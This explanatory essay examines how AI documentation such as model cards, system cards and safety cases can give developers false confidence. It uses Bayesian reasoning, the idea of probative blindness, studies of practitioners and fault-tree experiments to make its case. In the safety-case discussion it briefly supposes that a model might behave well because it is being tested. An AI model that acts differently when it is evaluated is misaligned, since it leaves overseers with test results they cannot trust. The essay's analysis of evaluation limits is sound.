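# How documentation artifacts give AI developers false confidence in their own systems

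## What AI developers document, and how to recognise false confidence

Documentation artifacts are records that a developer (the person or team that builds an AI system) makes or consults to describe the system's properties and risks. They include short reports on what a model does well and badly, longer reports on how developers tested it for dangerous behaviour, arguments that the remaining danger is acceptable, files kept for regulators, and charts that developers watch while the system runs. Both outsiders and developers read these records, and developers write them partly to find out how risky their own systems are.

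A team that finishes a report of this kind may feel more confident that its model is safe. It may have learned something, or it may have copied what it already knew into a template and been reassured by how the result looked. The two can feel much the same to the team. Telling them apart requires examining what went into the document and using a little probability theory.

### The documents and what goes into them

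The best-known format is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a one- or two-page record to accompany a trained machine-learning model. The template has nine parts: basic details of the model, its intended use, factors that might change its performance (such as who is in a picture or what camera took it), metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The team that trained the model normally fills in the card around the time of release, using test results and what its members remember about how they built the model. The nine parts are suggestions, and many published cards include little about the model's limitations.

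The proposal responded to systematic errors that people discovered only after models were in use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. An average can hide errors like these. If a classifier gets 40% of photographs wrong for a group that makes up a twentieth of the test set, and 2% wrong for everyone else, its overall error rate is 3.9%, which many teams would be happy to publish. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted results for each group, and for combinations of groups, next to the overall figure. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) repeats the caveat that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes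 it.

System cards are longer than model cards. A leading AI laboratory usually publishes one when it releases a model. Its evaluation and safety staff write the card from tests of the model's abilities, attempts to make it misbehave, and descriptions of the safeguards around it. The word "system" matters because a product includes filters, outside software and a user interface as well as a model. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), a review of 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 empirical studies, points out that components can behave differently when combined. Cards that report no problems in the individual components are therefore weak evidence that the whole system has none.

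In a risk report, a laboratory argues for its assessment of the danger its models pose at a given date, using test results, experience from deployment, and judgement about what the tests could not cover. The company's leaders read it when they decide whether to go ahead, and outsiders read it to see whether they agree. A related but older document is the safety case, a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and several AI developers have since written them into their safety policies. In the older industries, engineers begin the safety case at the start of development and revise it until they retire the system.

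Engineers decide once which measurements a dashboard will display and at what values it turns from green to red. Software then fills it from logs, during training or after release. The main readers are the developers themselves. The choice of measurements, which may have been made months ago by someone who has since left the team, still limits what anyone looking at the dashboard can notice.

Compliance documents are records made to show that a law, a standard or a company rule has been met. Legal or compliance staff typically assemble them before a launch or an audit, using material from engineers. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires technical documentation for certain systems. Such documents serve two purposes that can conflict. *Artefacts of risk management*, an article from the London School of Economics, places the risk register (a company's running list of its risks) on the boundary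 between managing risk and accounting for one's performance to others. It asks when people become so occupied with accounting for their performance that they neglect managing the risk.

Someone chose what to test in all of these, and that choice shapes the result. Winecoff and Bogen give the example of a music recommender whose developers measured how accurately it mirrored listeners' existing tastes. A good score on that measure is of little use to a team that wants to help people discover new genres. If the developers tested the model on last year's music, it may also do worse on this year's. Safeguards that held in the original model may fail after someone fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular task), and the old document won't show the change.

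### Whose confidence is at stake

Winecoff and Bogen divide the people around a document into producers, who write it, and consumers, who use it, and note that one person can be both. To understand false confidence, it helps to divide people by what they already know.

The developer's engineers have seen the system. They ran the tests or worked near the people who did, and they remember the odd result that someone decided not to investigate. A reviewer, such as a compliance colleague or an outside auditor, has usually seen the document and perhaps some of the evidence behind it. The outside reader (a customer, an official, a journalist) has only the published text, which may be less complete than the internal records because, as Winecoff and Bogen note, companies do not always disclose the most relevant details they have on file. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) also records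 a complaint that model cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people whom a model's outputs affect.

This section concerns the developer's confidence, and the reviewer's only where the developer relies on it. Developers were among the intended readers of model cards from the start. Mitchell and colleagues expected practitioners to use the cards to understand how well a model might work and to track its performance over time. But much of their case for the format is that other people who want to use a trained model have no way of knowing how it fails. A format that helps those people may do very little for someone who helped build the model.

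"The developer" is a simplification. In a large laboratory, the executive who approves a launch may never have looked at a raw test result, and depends on the documents almost as much as an outsider does. Winecoff and Bogen describe leaders who use documentation to decide whether to spend money on reducing a risk, or whether to launch at all. An engineer may therefore learn nothing from a system card that gives a director at the same company nearly everything they know about the system.

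### How much a clean document should reassure

False confidence is a belief that a system is safer than the available evidence warrants. This is different from being mistaken, because a team can be falsely confident about a system that happens to be sound, or can judge its evidence well and still, through bad luck, have a faulty system.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer. Let F be "the system has a serious fault" and D be "the document reports no serious fault". Then:

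P(F|D) = P(D|F) P(F) / [P(D|F) P(F) + P(D|not F) P(not F)]

P(F) is the probability of a fault before anyone reads the document, and P(F|D) is the probability after someone reads it and finds it clean. The difference between them depends mainly on P(D|F), the chance that the document would be clean even if the system were faulty.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Say the team starts with a 10% chance of a serious fault. Say also that 95% of sound systems get a clean document, the other 5% being false alarms. The risk that remains after a clean document then depends on how many faulty systems would have got one too:

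| Faulty systems that would still get a clean document | Risk of a serious fault after a clean document |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

In the second row, the team has written a whole document, which justifies lowering its risk estimate by only half a percentage point. If it now puts the risk at 2%, its false confidence amounts to underestimating the risk by a factor of nearly five. By the same formula, 2% would be justified only if the document came out clean for about 17% of faulty systems. The team is therefore treating a process that misses nine faults in ten as though it missed fewer than one in five.

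This framing is useful because people rarely state P(D|F), and readers can't infer it from the document itself. A document that would have revealed the fault may be worded identically to one that wouldn't have. Estimating P(D|F) therefore requires outside evidence, such as the share of systems later found to be faulty that had clean documentation.

A simpler check, which needs no numbers, is whether a team can describe a model card that would have made it delay the release. If it can't, it has little reason to feel reassured by the one it has, because a document can reassure a team only to the extent that it could have alarmed it. In the 90% case, a document that reports a serious fault should raise the risk only from 10% to about 18%, because most such reports are false alarms. In the 20% case, it should raise the risk to 64%. In both cases, the average risk across the possible outcomes,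 weighted by how often each happens, must still be 10%.

Developers face a further difficulty, which outside readers mostly escape. Call E everything the team knew before it sat down to write: the test scores, the bug reports, the strange output that somebody saw in March. If the team writes the document entirely from E, then

P(F|E and D) = P(F|E)

and finishing the document should not change its estimate at all, however carefully it did the writing. A stranger who has never seen E can properly move a long way on reading the same pages. The engineer who moves with the stranger is counting the evidence twice.

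The same mistake can spread across several documents. Suppose a model card, a system card and a compliance file all draw on one set of good tests (the 20% case). The first clean document justifies lowering the estimated risk from 10% to 2.3%. A director who treats the second as fresh evidence will lower it to 0.5%, and the third will lower it further, but the estimate should stay at 2.3% because all three documents report the same tests. A reviewer's approval can create the same false confidence if the reviewer looked only at the document. The developer is reassured by the signature, even though the reviewer relied on the developer's tests and did not examine the system.

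Writing documentation can still give a team new information or lead it to make the system safer. The template may call for a breakdown by group that nobody had run, which would give the team new evidence. One engineer may write down a failure that the others had never heard about. Or the team may notice a hazard and fix it, which makes the system safer and lowers P(F) itself. Winecoff and Bogen separate the process of documentation from the finished artifact for roughly this reason, since the process might lead practitioners to make different decisions about how to reduce harms. The team at the beginning should therefore keep last week's estimate unless one of these things happened while it wrote.

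### Probative blindness

Safety engineers had a name for the general problem before AI laboratories began to publish system cards. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) call it "probative blindness" when safety activities provide unwarranted assurance. Evidence is probative if it helps to prove something. They see the problem both in hindsight analysis of accidents and in daily safety work, where no accident has exposed it. They distinguish it from other phenomena, collect historical instances, and discuss their characteristics and causes, so that people can examine their current safety activities and ask what those activities prove.

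In terms of the formula, an activity is probatively blind when P(D|F) is close to P(D|not F) and people feel reassured anyway. In such a case, the hazard analysis, review meeting or model card would have shown no problem whether or not the fault was there.

Three other failures are easy to confuse with this one. The first is when a good test happens to miss a fault. If the process catches four faults in five, a team that lowers its estimate of the chance of a fault from 10% to 2.3% has reasoned correctly, even if its own system has a fault that the process missed. The second is lying, when an author knows about a fault and leaves it out. This misleads readers, but the author still has an accurate view of the system. The third is when a team does no safety work, knows it, and keeps its estimate at 10%. That team is in a better position than one that did a worthless analysis and now believes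 2%, because it still has a reason to look for faults.

In an earlier and slightly different description, McDermid (2014), in *Probative blindness*, a keynote to a system safety conference in Manchester, spoke of safety activity that fails to update beliefs about safety. Unwarranted assurance suggests that confidence has gone up, while here beliefs stay the same, but the two descriptions are compatible if the team was too confident to begin with. Developers who have always assumed a 2% risk, and whose evidence supports 10%, can carry out a long analysis and still believe the risk is 2%. Their estimate now has a document behind it, so a colleague who wants to challenge it has to dispute the document as well.

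An activity gets into this state when people ignore contrary evidence or do not seek it. The safety engineer Peter Bishop summed up the keynote as being about such people in a message to an engineers' mailing list (Bishop, 2014, *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*). If nobody seeks contrary evidence, no test exists that could reveal the fault. If people ignore it, a test does reveal the fault, but someone explains it away before it is written down. In both cases the document shows no fault, and P(D|F) rises towards one.

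Bishop thought the idea could well apply to the battery fire on the Boeing 787. Others in the discussion had pointed out that standard battery handbooks covered thermal runaway, the self-feeding overheating of lithium cells. One of them, Matthew Squair, argued that the 787 team and the American aviation regulator had both misunderstood what they could learn from testing in that setting. These are the opinions of informed engineers on a mailing list, but the case is still a good illustration because the missing knowledge was in standard handbooks and the tests had been done.

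Part of the trouble may be where safety staff direct their attention. Reiman and Rollenhagen, in a review of biases in safety management, aim to describe what safety professionals usually look for and what they might miss as a result. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish "safety work", which is what an organisation does to manage safety, from the "safety of work", which is the prevention of injury. They argue, more radically, that safety work is primarily a performance. It may prevent injuries, but it also serves other purposes. If they are right, an organisation can keep an analysis that proves nothing for years because it still serves those purposes. *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) examines one of them, how a written safety document can let work begin.

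Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases for advanced AI could become "paper safety", a phrase they borrow for safety cases that merely confirm and rubber-stamp a conclusion. They object that much of the work on these cases argues that a model is safe to deploy because its developer looked for problems at deployment and found none. Aircraft engines, they argue, are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and testing is one step among many. In the formula, careful design lowers P(F) before any test takes place. A clean test at the end is weaker evidence of safety when P(D|F) is higher, and P(D|F) could be high for a model that might behave well because it is being tested.

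Not everyone thinks a better safety case is the remedy. Feakins and colleagues discuss the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who holds that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that gathering evidence about risk throughout development is what a safety case is for. Both sides want the evidence, and neither wants approval without scrutiny. They disagree about whether people who have set out to argue that a system is safe will keep looking for signs that it isn't, and neither side's argument rests on a measurement of that behaviour. Feakins and colleagues grant that the AI work they criticise uses rigorous evaluation methods and does not aim to produce confirmatory documents.

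## What studies of AI developers who write documentation have found

A few researchers have given AI practitioners documentation artifacts and studied the effects. Most of the results favour documentation. Practitioners who had a description of the data or a model-card template raised more ethical problems than those who did not, and developers who read a risk report became less sure of a choice they had just made.

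How much these studies show about false confidence depends on what the researchers measured. If a team is building a face recognition system from photographs of mostly light-skinned people, researchers could measure whether the team notices the imbalance, how it rates the resulting risk (as "high" or as 10%, for example), whether its ratings are well calibrated, or whether it delays the release. Ratings are well calibrated if, across many such judgements, the faults the team calls 10% likely turn up about a tenth of the time. These outcomes can vary independently. A team that notices and records three new problems may even feel so thorough that it underestimates what it has missed.

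### Noticing problems

The best evidence on noticing problems comes from an experiment with datasheets, which are roughly model cards for datasets and record who collected the data, how, and for what. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 23 people who worked with or studied machine learning an assignment from a chain of jewellery shops that wanted software to find faces in its security footage, and later to recognise repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour. Participants had about 25 minutes to look through 171 sample photographs and plan what to do, while thinking aloud. Boyd chose the photographs so that about nine in ten showed white people and seven in ten showed men. Eleven participants also received a datasheet.

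Seven of the eleven participants who had a datasheet raised an ethical problem before anyone asked about one, compared with four of the twelve who had no datasheet. Ten of the eleven read at least some of it without encouragement, which Boyd had not expected. One engineer was skimming it and saying "don't care" at the sections on restrictions and confidentiality, until a question came up about whether anyone had analysed the effect on the people in the photographs. The datasheet's answer was no, and the engineer said, "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." Requiring authors to answer such questions, even with a "no", can evidently alarm readers who would not have thought to ask them.

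The groups were small enough that chance could explain the gap. If the datasheet made no difference and 11 of the 23 participants were going to speak up anyway, random assignment would put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time. Participants who didn't mention a problem may also still have noticed it. Boyd points out that some people without a datasheet may have thought it was outside the task. By the end of a final interview that worked up to a direct question about ethics, 22 of the 23 had named at least one issue. The remaining participant had a datasheet but had not read it.

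The participants were also reading about someone else's data, in a document that stated that the photographs were mostly of white men. An author who fills in a datasheet from memory has less to learn from it.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, studied a situation closer to that of a developer who writes documentation. They built DocML, an add-on for the notebook software in which many data scientists write and run code. It lists the sections of a model card in a panel beside the code, explains a section when the user points at it, links to good examples, and warns about empty sections. Eight participants used DocML and eight worked without it. Each had about 20 minutes to choose between two models in an unfamiliar notebook and complete the model card for their choice, then another 20 to build a new model and update the documentation.

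Three of the eight people given DocML wrote something about ethics, for example that the model used race as an input. None of the eight without it did, and their additions were mostly about how the model performed. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If three people were going to write about ethics regardless, all three would land in the DocML group by chance one time in ten. Because of a technical fault, one of the three got access to the tool only at the end of the second task. Without that person, the chance of such a favourable split rises to one in five.

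Bhat and colleagues also planted three mismatches between the card and the code: a wrong software library, wrong training settings, and a wrong description of the data. Of everything tested in the experiments, these come closest to faults with a known answer. The eight people with DocML corrected 9 of 24 mismatches, and the eight without it corrected 10. Cards written with DocML were therefore no more accurate on these points, although they covered more of the context in which the model would be used.

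Participants' guesses about what the researcher wants may also affect the results. Everyone in the DocML experiment had just learned about model cards from a survey, so the experiment compared a reminder alone with a reminder plus a tool. Bhat and colleagues say that a laboratory session is a poor place to measure the effect of nudging. A heading such as "Ethical Considerations" is a strong hint when someone is recording the participant's screen, but it may be a much weaker one for a developer the evening before a launch. Boyd's design handles this better because nobody mentioned ethics to the participants until the interview.

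### Documenting one's own model

In a later study, *Evaluation of AI Ethics Tools in Language Models* (2025), Silva, Moreira and colleagues interviewed 11 developers of four Portuguese language models about their own systems. In hour-long sessions spread over two or three months, the interviewers took each team through a model card and Harms Modeling, a Microsoft questionnaire about whom a technology could hurt and how badly. They wrote up the answers, returned the documents, and asked each developer which of 24 risks applied to the model and which document had best addressed each one. Ten of the 11 replied. Silva and colleagues concluded that the documents helped developers formulate general ethical considerations but did not help them identify possible harms specific to a Portuguese model.

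In a pilot, three developers of another model, CAPIVARA, completed four questionnaires. Two said they had assessed the ethics of their model beforehand but had considered only two issues, and that the questionnaires had brought out others. All three agreed that the model card was useful for identifying risks. But two of the three said that none of the four questionnaires had led them to discuss scams, disinformation campaigns, malicious code or the model's poor representation of Brazilian culture.

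The developers in the pilot happened to complete Harms Modeling last. It raised issues that the other three documents had not, and the developers said they would probably have filled in the others differently if they had done it first. The model card had taken them about two hours. If they had stopped there, as most teams would, they would have had a finished card that they considered useful, but they would not have learned from it about the issues that Harms Modeling raised.

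The developers judged all this afterwards, from the finished documents, and Silva and colleagues did not ask how risky they thought their models were before the interviews. The study can therefore show that developers credited the documents with revealing risks, but not whether they ended up thinking their models were more or less safe.

### What developers say and what they write

Noticing a problem while writing a document helps later readers only if the writer records it. In *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models* (2024), an extended version of a 2022 paper, Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues compared what people said while filling in a model card with what they wrote. The eight participants had completed or were pursuing graduate degrees in computer science, and seven had built machine-learning systems professionally. Each imagined developing a system that scored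 either loan applicants or university applicants. The researchers first gave everyone a summary of four principles from medical ethics, so it is unsurprising that ethics came up. They did not compare using a model card with working without one.

Participants spoke of undesirable consequences 14 times and wrote about them twice. They made nine mentions of people the system might affect, most often in the interview after the task and never in a card. One participant, working on the loan system, said aloud that asking for applicants' addresses would be "a little unethical" but included the address anyway. The participant later wrote in the card that the model might pick up a spurious link between address and income, but didn't call this an ethical problem. Another recalled removing age from the inputs because using it wasn't fair, but the finished card still listed age as a variable.

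Some loss is natural, since people talk through options that they then drop, but Nunes and colleagues had expected at least the conclusions to reach the card, and often they did not. When asked, all eight participants said they had left out nothing relevant. The researchers suggest that the template may have had no obvious place for these thoughts, or that people are reluctant to commit themselves in writing on sensitive matters.

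The concern developers most often wrote down was that the system should not decide alone. Seven of the eight wanted to limit its autonomy, and several wrote that a loan officer or an admissions committee should make the final decision. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the remaining risk with someone outside the team, who would have to catch the model's errors using a card that omits much of what worried its author.

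The participant with the address problem knew about it when writing the document, so the risk of false confidence comes later. A colleague who joined the project afterwards would read a less worrying account, and so might the same participant a year on, having forgotten the conversation. Omissions like these raise P(D|F), the chance of a clean document despite a fault.

People who know a subject well can also find it hard to tell what newcomers don't know about it. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), 14 practitioners at one large technology company answered questions from a datasheet template and often had trouble providing information that someone unfamiliar with their datasets might need. This interview study did not measure how risky the practitioners thought their data were.

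### Ratings and confidence

The largest set of experiments, reported in *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), measured a kind of confidence and found that it fell. The paper presents a system, also called RiskRAG, that drafts the risk section of a model's documentation, which most published model cards lack. The system searches the cards of similar models and a database of real AI incidents, and the language model GPT-4o turns the results into a ranked list of risks and remedies tied to particular uses. Sixteen developers helped design the format in five rounds of interviews. They asked for examples of real uses, a clear order of importance, and brevity, since one of them said few people would read through a whole section of text.

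Rao and colleagues then asked 50 developers to write emails to their manager requesting approval to use a language model in hiring. Each developer wrote two, one using the risk sections of an ordinary model card and one using a RiskRAG report on a different model. On a five-point scale, they gave RiskRAG 4.46 for covering a wide range of risks and the ordinary cards 3.40, and 74% preferred RiskRAG. Because developers were rating the documents, a high rating for coverage may mean that they learned a lot about the model, or only that they came to believe the list of risks was complete. The task also required every participant to argue for using the model, even though the email had to be candid about the risks.

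A final, more informative study had 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. Participants chose which of two models a media company should use for a task such as describing photographs, and rated how confident they were that they could pick the better one. They then read a short account of a real incident and a risk report on each model, and could change their minds. Everyone did this once with ordinary cards and once with RiskRAG.

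The developers became less confident after reading the reports, by more than chance would easily explain. With RiskRAG, they also named more risks and remedies when they explained their choice. Rao and colleagues had deliberately picked models of similar quality so that there was no right answer, so it was probably an improvement for developers to be less sure they knew it. Reading documentation therefore does not always make developers more confident.

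Confidence fell further with RiskRAG than with ordinary cards, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In both conditions, developers saw the incident at the same time as the report, so the study can't show which of them lowered confidence. One of the incidents was a photo system that had labelled a Black couple as "gorillas", which might have shaken anyone's confidence even without a report. Developers may also have taken the extra risks they named directly from the longer list in front of them.

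More importantly for the question of false confidence, the participants rated their own ability to choose between other people's models. Someone can be unsure which of two models is better but quite sure that both are safe. Rao and colleagues did not test what developers believe after signing an AI-drafted report on a model of their own. The draft might reduce false confidence by listing a risk the developer had never considered, or increase it if the developer skims a plausible list and takes its length as a sign that someone was careful.

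Boyd recorded a small instance of that last reaction. One engineer took the datasheet's existence as a sign that "some of the concerns about the data use have obviously been aired", but then read it closely and critically and spent more than nine minutes working through the ethical problems, longer than any other participant. The reassurance did no harm in this session, where the engineer had nothing else to do. An engineer with less time might have assumed that somebody had already dealt with the concerns and stopped there.

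### Decisions

None of these researchers followed a real system to release, and the hypothetical decisions they recorded are hard to interpret. In RiskRAG's final study, 82% of developers changed their choice of model after reading a RiskRAG report, compared with 76% after reading ordinary cards, a difference of about two people out of 38. In any case, switching between models of similar quality is different from deciding to release neither.

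Boyd's participants had more freedom. Four considered replacing the dataset, and all four had the datasheet. But the one who considered stopping the project did not have it, and Boyd judged that participants made too few unprompted decisions to compare the groups. The plans also show that noticing a problem did not determine how a participant responded to it. One participant noticed that most of the photographs were of light-skinned people and looked for a way to darken their skin with software. Another, who had been given the datasheet, concluded that missing a thief would be worse than flagging an innocent shopper, while a third thought that a false match could put someone's life in danger.

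The developers of CAPIVARA gave a practical reason to expect few changes. They filled in the questionnaires after the model was finished, when changing it without making it perform worse was often not feasible. They wanted something to use earlier. If that is typical, developers who write a card just before release may learn about a risk when they can do little except describe it.

### Calibration

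Set against the four outcomes, the studies measured the following:

| Study | Noticing | Rating of risk or confidence | Calibration | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd | Problems raised while working | None | None | Plans for an imaginary project |
| Bhat and colleagues | Additions and corrections to a card | None | None | None |
| Nunes and colleagues | Spoken and written remarks | None | None | None |
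| Rao and colleagues, final study | Risks named in explanations | Confidence in choosing a model, before and after | None | Choice between two models |
| Silva and colleagues | Risks that developers credited to each document | Whether each risk applied, afterwards only | None | None |

None of these studies measured how well calibrated developers were about their own system before and after documenting it. Nor did any observe staff at a leading AI laboratory writing a system card or risk report, where the stakes are higher and the writers can draw on months of test results.

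To measure calibration, a researcher would have to ask developers how likely it was that their system had a clearly defined fault, ask again after they had written the document, and then check whether the fault was there. A second group would need to spend the same amount of time on something else, such as further testing, because people may grow more confident just from working longer with a model.

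A study of whether documentation makes developers overconfident would also need to follow many systems. Suppose that writing a model card lowers the average team's estimate of the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 2%, while the true rate stays at 10%. A researcher who followed 20 such systems would have a 12% chance of finding no faults, which would make the overconfident teams look right. With 50 systems, that chance drops to about half a percent. But a laboratory may release only a few major models a year, a serious fault may take many months to come to light, and people may then disagree about whether it was a fault.

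This kind of research is easier in other professions. Auditors and surgical teams use checklists in work they repeat often, and a researcher can give a hundred auditors the same accounts with the same hidden fraud, or look up what happened to the surgical patients. Researchers can then tell whether a document improved people's judgement or only their opinion of it. Applying the findings to AI developers still requires an inference, because an auditor examines somebody else's books, while a developer who writes a model card is judging their own work. The developer knows more about where the faults might be and has more reason to hope there are none.

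## How a list of risks hides the risks left off it

Researchers who studied AI developers recorded which risks people noticed with a document in front of them, but not how people judge the risks a document leaves out. Psychologists tested a similar question in the 1970s by showing people a list of reasons a car might fail to start. People whose list lacked some of the main reasons gave far too little weight to the missing ones.

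The risk section of a model card is also a list, and a developer who reads through it before a release may make the same mistake. The evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on students and mechanics, along with counts of what developers put in their cards.

### The fault-tree experiments

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to work out how a system could fail. The failure goes at the top, and each branch below it stands for a group of causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted by Routledge in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used a tree for a car that will not start. It had six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. Some participants saw the whole tree, and others saw a version without three of the named branches.

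Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, later set out the results. College students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. These were their average answers:

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Without starting, ignition and mischief (29 students) | Without battery, fuel and engine (26 students) |
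|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "All other", if consistent with the full tree | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Readers of the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches put 14 delays under "all other problems". If they had fully allowed for the missing branches, they would have put 46.8 there, which is the 7.8 from the full tree plus the 39 that belonged to those branches. Only about 16% of the missing delays went to "all other problems", and the rest went to the battery, the fuel system and the engine, even though the instructions warned everyone that the main categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

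The answers had to add up to 100, so anyone who underrated one branch had to overrate another, and the total could not fall. A second study removed that requirement. People who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start, from all causes together, than people who saw the full tree did. This result bears most directly on false confidence, because a shorter list of faults made the cars seem more reliable when they were not.

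The psychologists also gave the task to professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people, but the mechanics did a little better than that suggests. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the one without starting, ignition and mischief. The first group attributed 6 delays in 100 to "all other problems". To match them, the second group should have attributed about 44 to that category, but they attributed 21.5. They therefore put about 40% of the missing delays in the right category, compared with 16% for the students, although in groups this small the difference could be chance. This is still a poor result for people who repair cars for a living. The first group attributed nearly 25 delays in 100 to the ignition system alone, more than the second group allowed for the ignition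 system and everything else missing from their tree.

The figure of 46.8 comes from other students' estimates, not from a count of broken-down cars. Among the people who saw the full tree, students blamed the battery for 26 delays in 100, while mechanics blamed it for 41. The experiments show that people's estimates depended on how the tree was drawn, so some of the estimates must have been wrong, but the experiments don't show that the people who saw the full tree were right.

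### Why missing causes get too little weight

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first was availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A branch labelled "ignition system" brings a faulty ignition switch to mind, but the words "all other problems" don't. The second was ambiguity. Someone who thinks of a corroded cable may count it under the battery when the designer meant it to go elsewhere. The third was credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important, which would make a low figure for "all other problems" reasonable.

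To separate the possible explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the cover story and observed people listing causes of a fault and sorting causes into categories. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that ambiguity added to the problem wherever a fault tree's designers could not remove it. Credibility explained none of the effect, even though participants had clear ideas about what a credible tree should contain.

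The finding on credibility matters particularly for developers who write their own lists. A risk that didn't come to mind when a developer was writing the card probably won't come to mind when the same developer reads it back, so availability can mislead developers even about their own work. If people underrated missing causes because they trusted the list's author instead, developers who remembered writing their list hastily would be fairly safe. Applying the finding to developers is an inference, since the students and mechanics were looking at a tree somebody else had drawn. Slovic and colleagues made a similar inference, warning that people "may inadvertently be manipulating their own perceptions" through casual decisions about how to organise what they know.

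Fox and Clemen proposed a different mechanism in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They suggest that people start by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Each category would start at about 14% if seven were listed, or 25% if four were. Their five studies support this, and they argue that availability and ambiguity cannot fully explain the pattern.

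A drift towards equal shares cannot fully explain the car results either. Someone who believed that "all other problems" caused 47 delays, and who drifted towards an equal share of 25, would have given an estimate between the two. The students gave 14 and the mechanics 21.5, both below 25. Something must already have lowered their belief, most likely a failure to think of the missing causes, so both mechanisms probably operate.

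Expertise helps only partly. Fox and Clemen found that the pull towards equal shares weakened as people knew more about the subject, though leading decision analysts still showed it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a comparison of experts and laymen, similarly reports that people who knew more about the field judged pruned fault trees more accurately and with less bias, but still did not adjust fully. AI developers know a great deal about their own models, but their training may not cover how fraudsters work in the way a mechanic's training covers the ignition system. Expertise would then protect developers least against the risks furthest from their own field.

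### From the fault tree to the model card

Developers usually fill in a model card under headings that someone else chose before the model existed. In the original template, as Bhat and colleagues describe it, "Ethical Considerations" covers the use of sensitive data, foreseen risks and what the team did about them, and "Intended Use" includes uses that are out of scope. The template is most detailed about differences in performance between groups of people. "Caveats and Recommendations" is an "all other problems" category for concerns that don't fit elsewhere, but nobody has to estimate how much of the risk belongs there.

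A developer who has adapted an existing model may fill in the risk headings by pasting in the original developer's risk section. The copied entries may well be accurate, since many flaws carry over to the adapted model. But the section will also omit any risks the original developer forgot, and the person copying it has skipped the one step that required them to think for themselves about what could go wrong.

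The risks missing from a list are unlikely to be a random selection. Slovic and colleagues collected ways that experts overlook paths to disaster, several of which involve human behaviour or events that affect many parts of a system at once. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency core-cooling systems because nobody had kept their control cables apart. An engineer who listed the faults of each cooling system separately would have had no place on the list for that fire. Similarly, a developer who lists risks by going through test results has no obvious place for a risk that depends on what strangers will do with the model.

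A list of risks can also mislead people who read the finished document. Participants in the car experiment underestimated how much was left off their list, even though it had a line for everything else and they were warned that it was incomplete. A typical model card names a few risks and gives no estimate of what is missing.

These invented numbers illustrate how this could affect a team's judgement. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a serious incident in its first year, and treat the small chances of each kind of incident as if they added up. The team's card leaves out deliberate misuse and leaks of private data. When the team uses the card to estimate the chance of "anything else", it assigns 16% of the missing risk to that category, as the students did.

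| Cause of a serious incident | Actual chance | Team's estimate from the card |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 3% | 3% |
| Biased or abusive output | 2% | 2% |
| Deliberate misuse | 3% | no entry |
| Leaks of private data | 1% | no entry |
| Anything else | 1% | 1.6% |
| Total | 10% | 6.6% |

So far the team has underestimated the risk by a factor of about 1.5. If the team then eliminates both risks on its list, it will believe that a 1.6% risk remains when the actual figure is 5%, an underestimate by a factor of about three. As a team reduces the risks it has listed, unlisted risks make up a larger share of the danger that remains.

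The example assumes that the team weighs the listed risks correctly. If the team overrates them, as the students overrated the battery, its total will be closer to the truth, but it will put its effort in the wrong places.

### What developers put in their cards

The largest public collection of model cards is on Hugging Face, a website where companies, universities and individuals share trained models. Hugging Face offers a template and shows each model's description under the label "Model Card", but when Bhat and colleagues studied the site, it did not check descriptions before publishing them.

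Rao and colleagues drew on about 450,000 of these cards to build RiskRAG. They reported that 14% of the cards mentioned risks, and that 96% of those had risk text identical to that in an initial set of 2,672 cards. Most of the identical text came from a default template. In a 2025 companion paper, *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues searched 461,181 cards from July 2024 for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects, and found 64,116 cards that had one. In 52,983 of these, the developer had left the default template in place. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, contained any actual risks.

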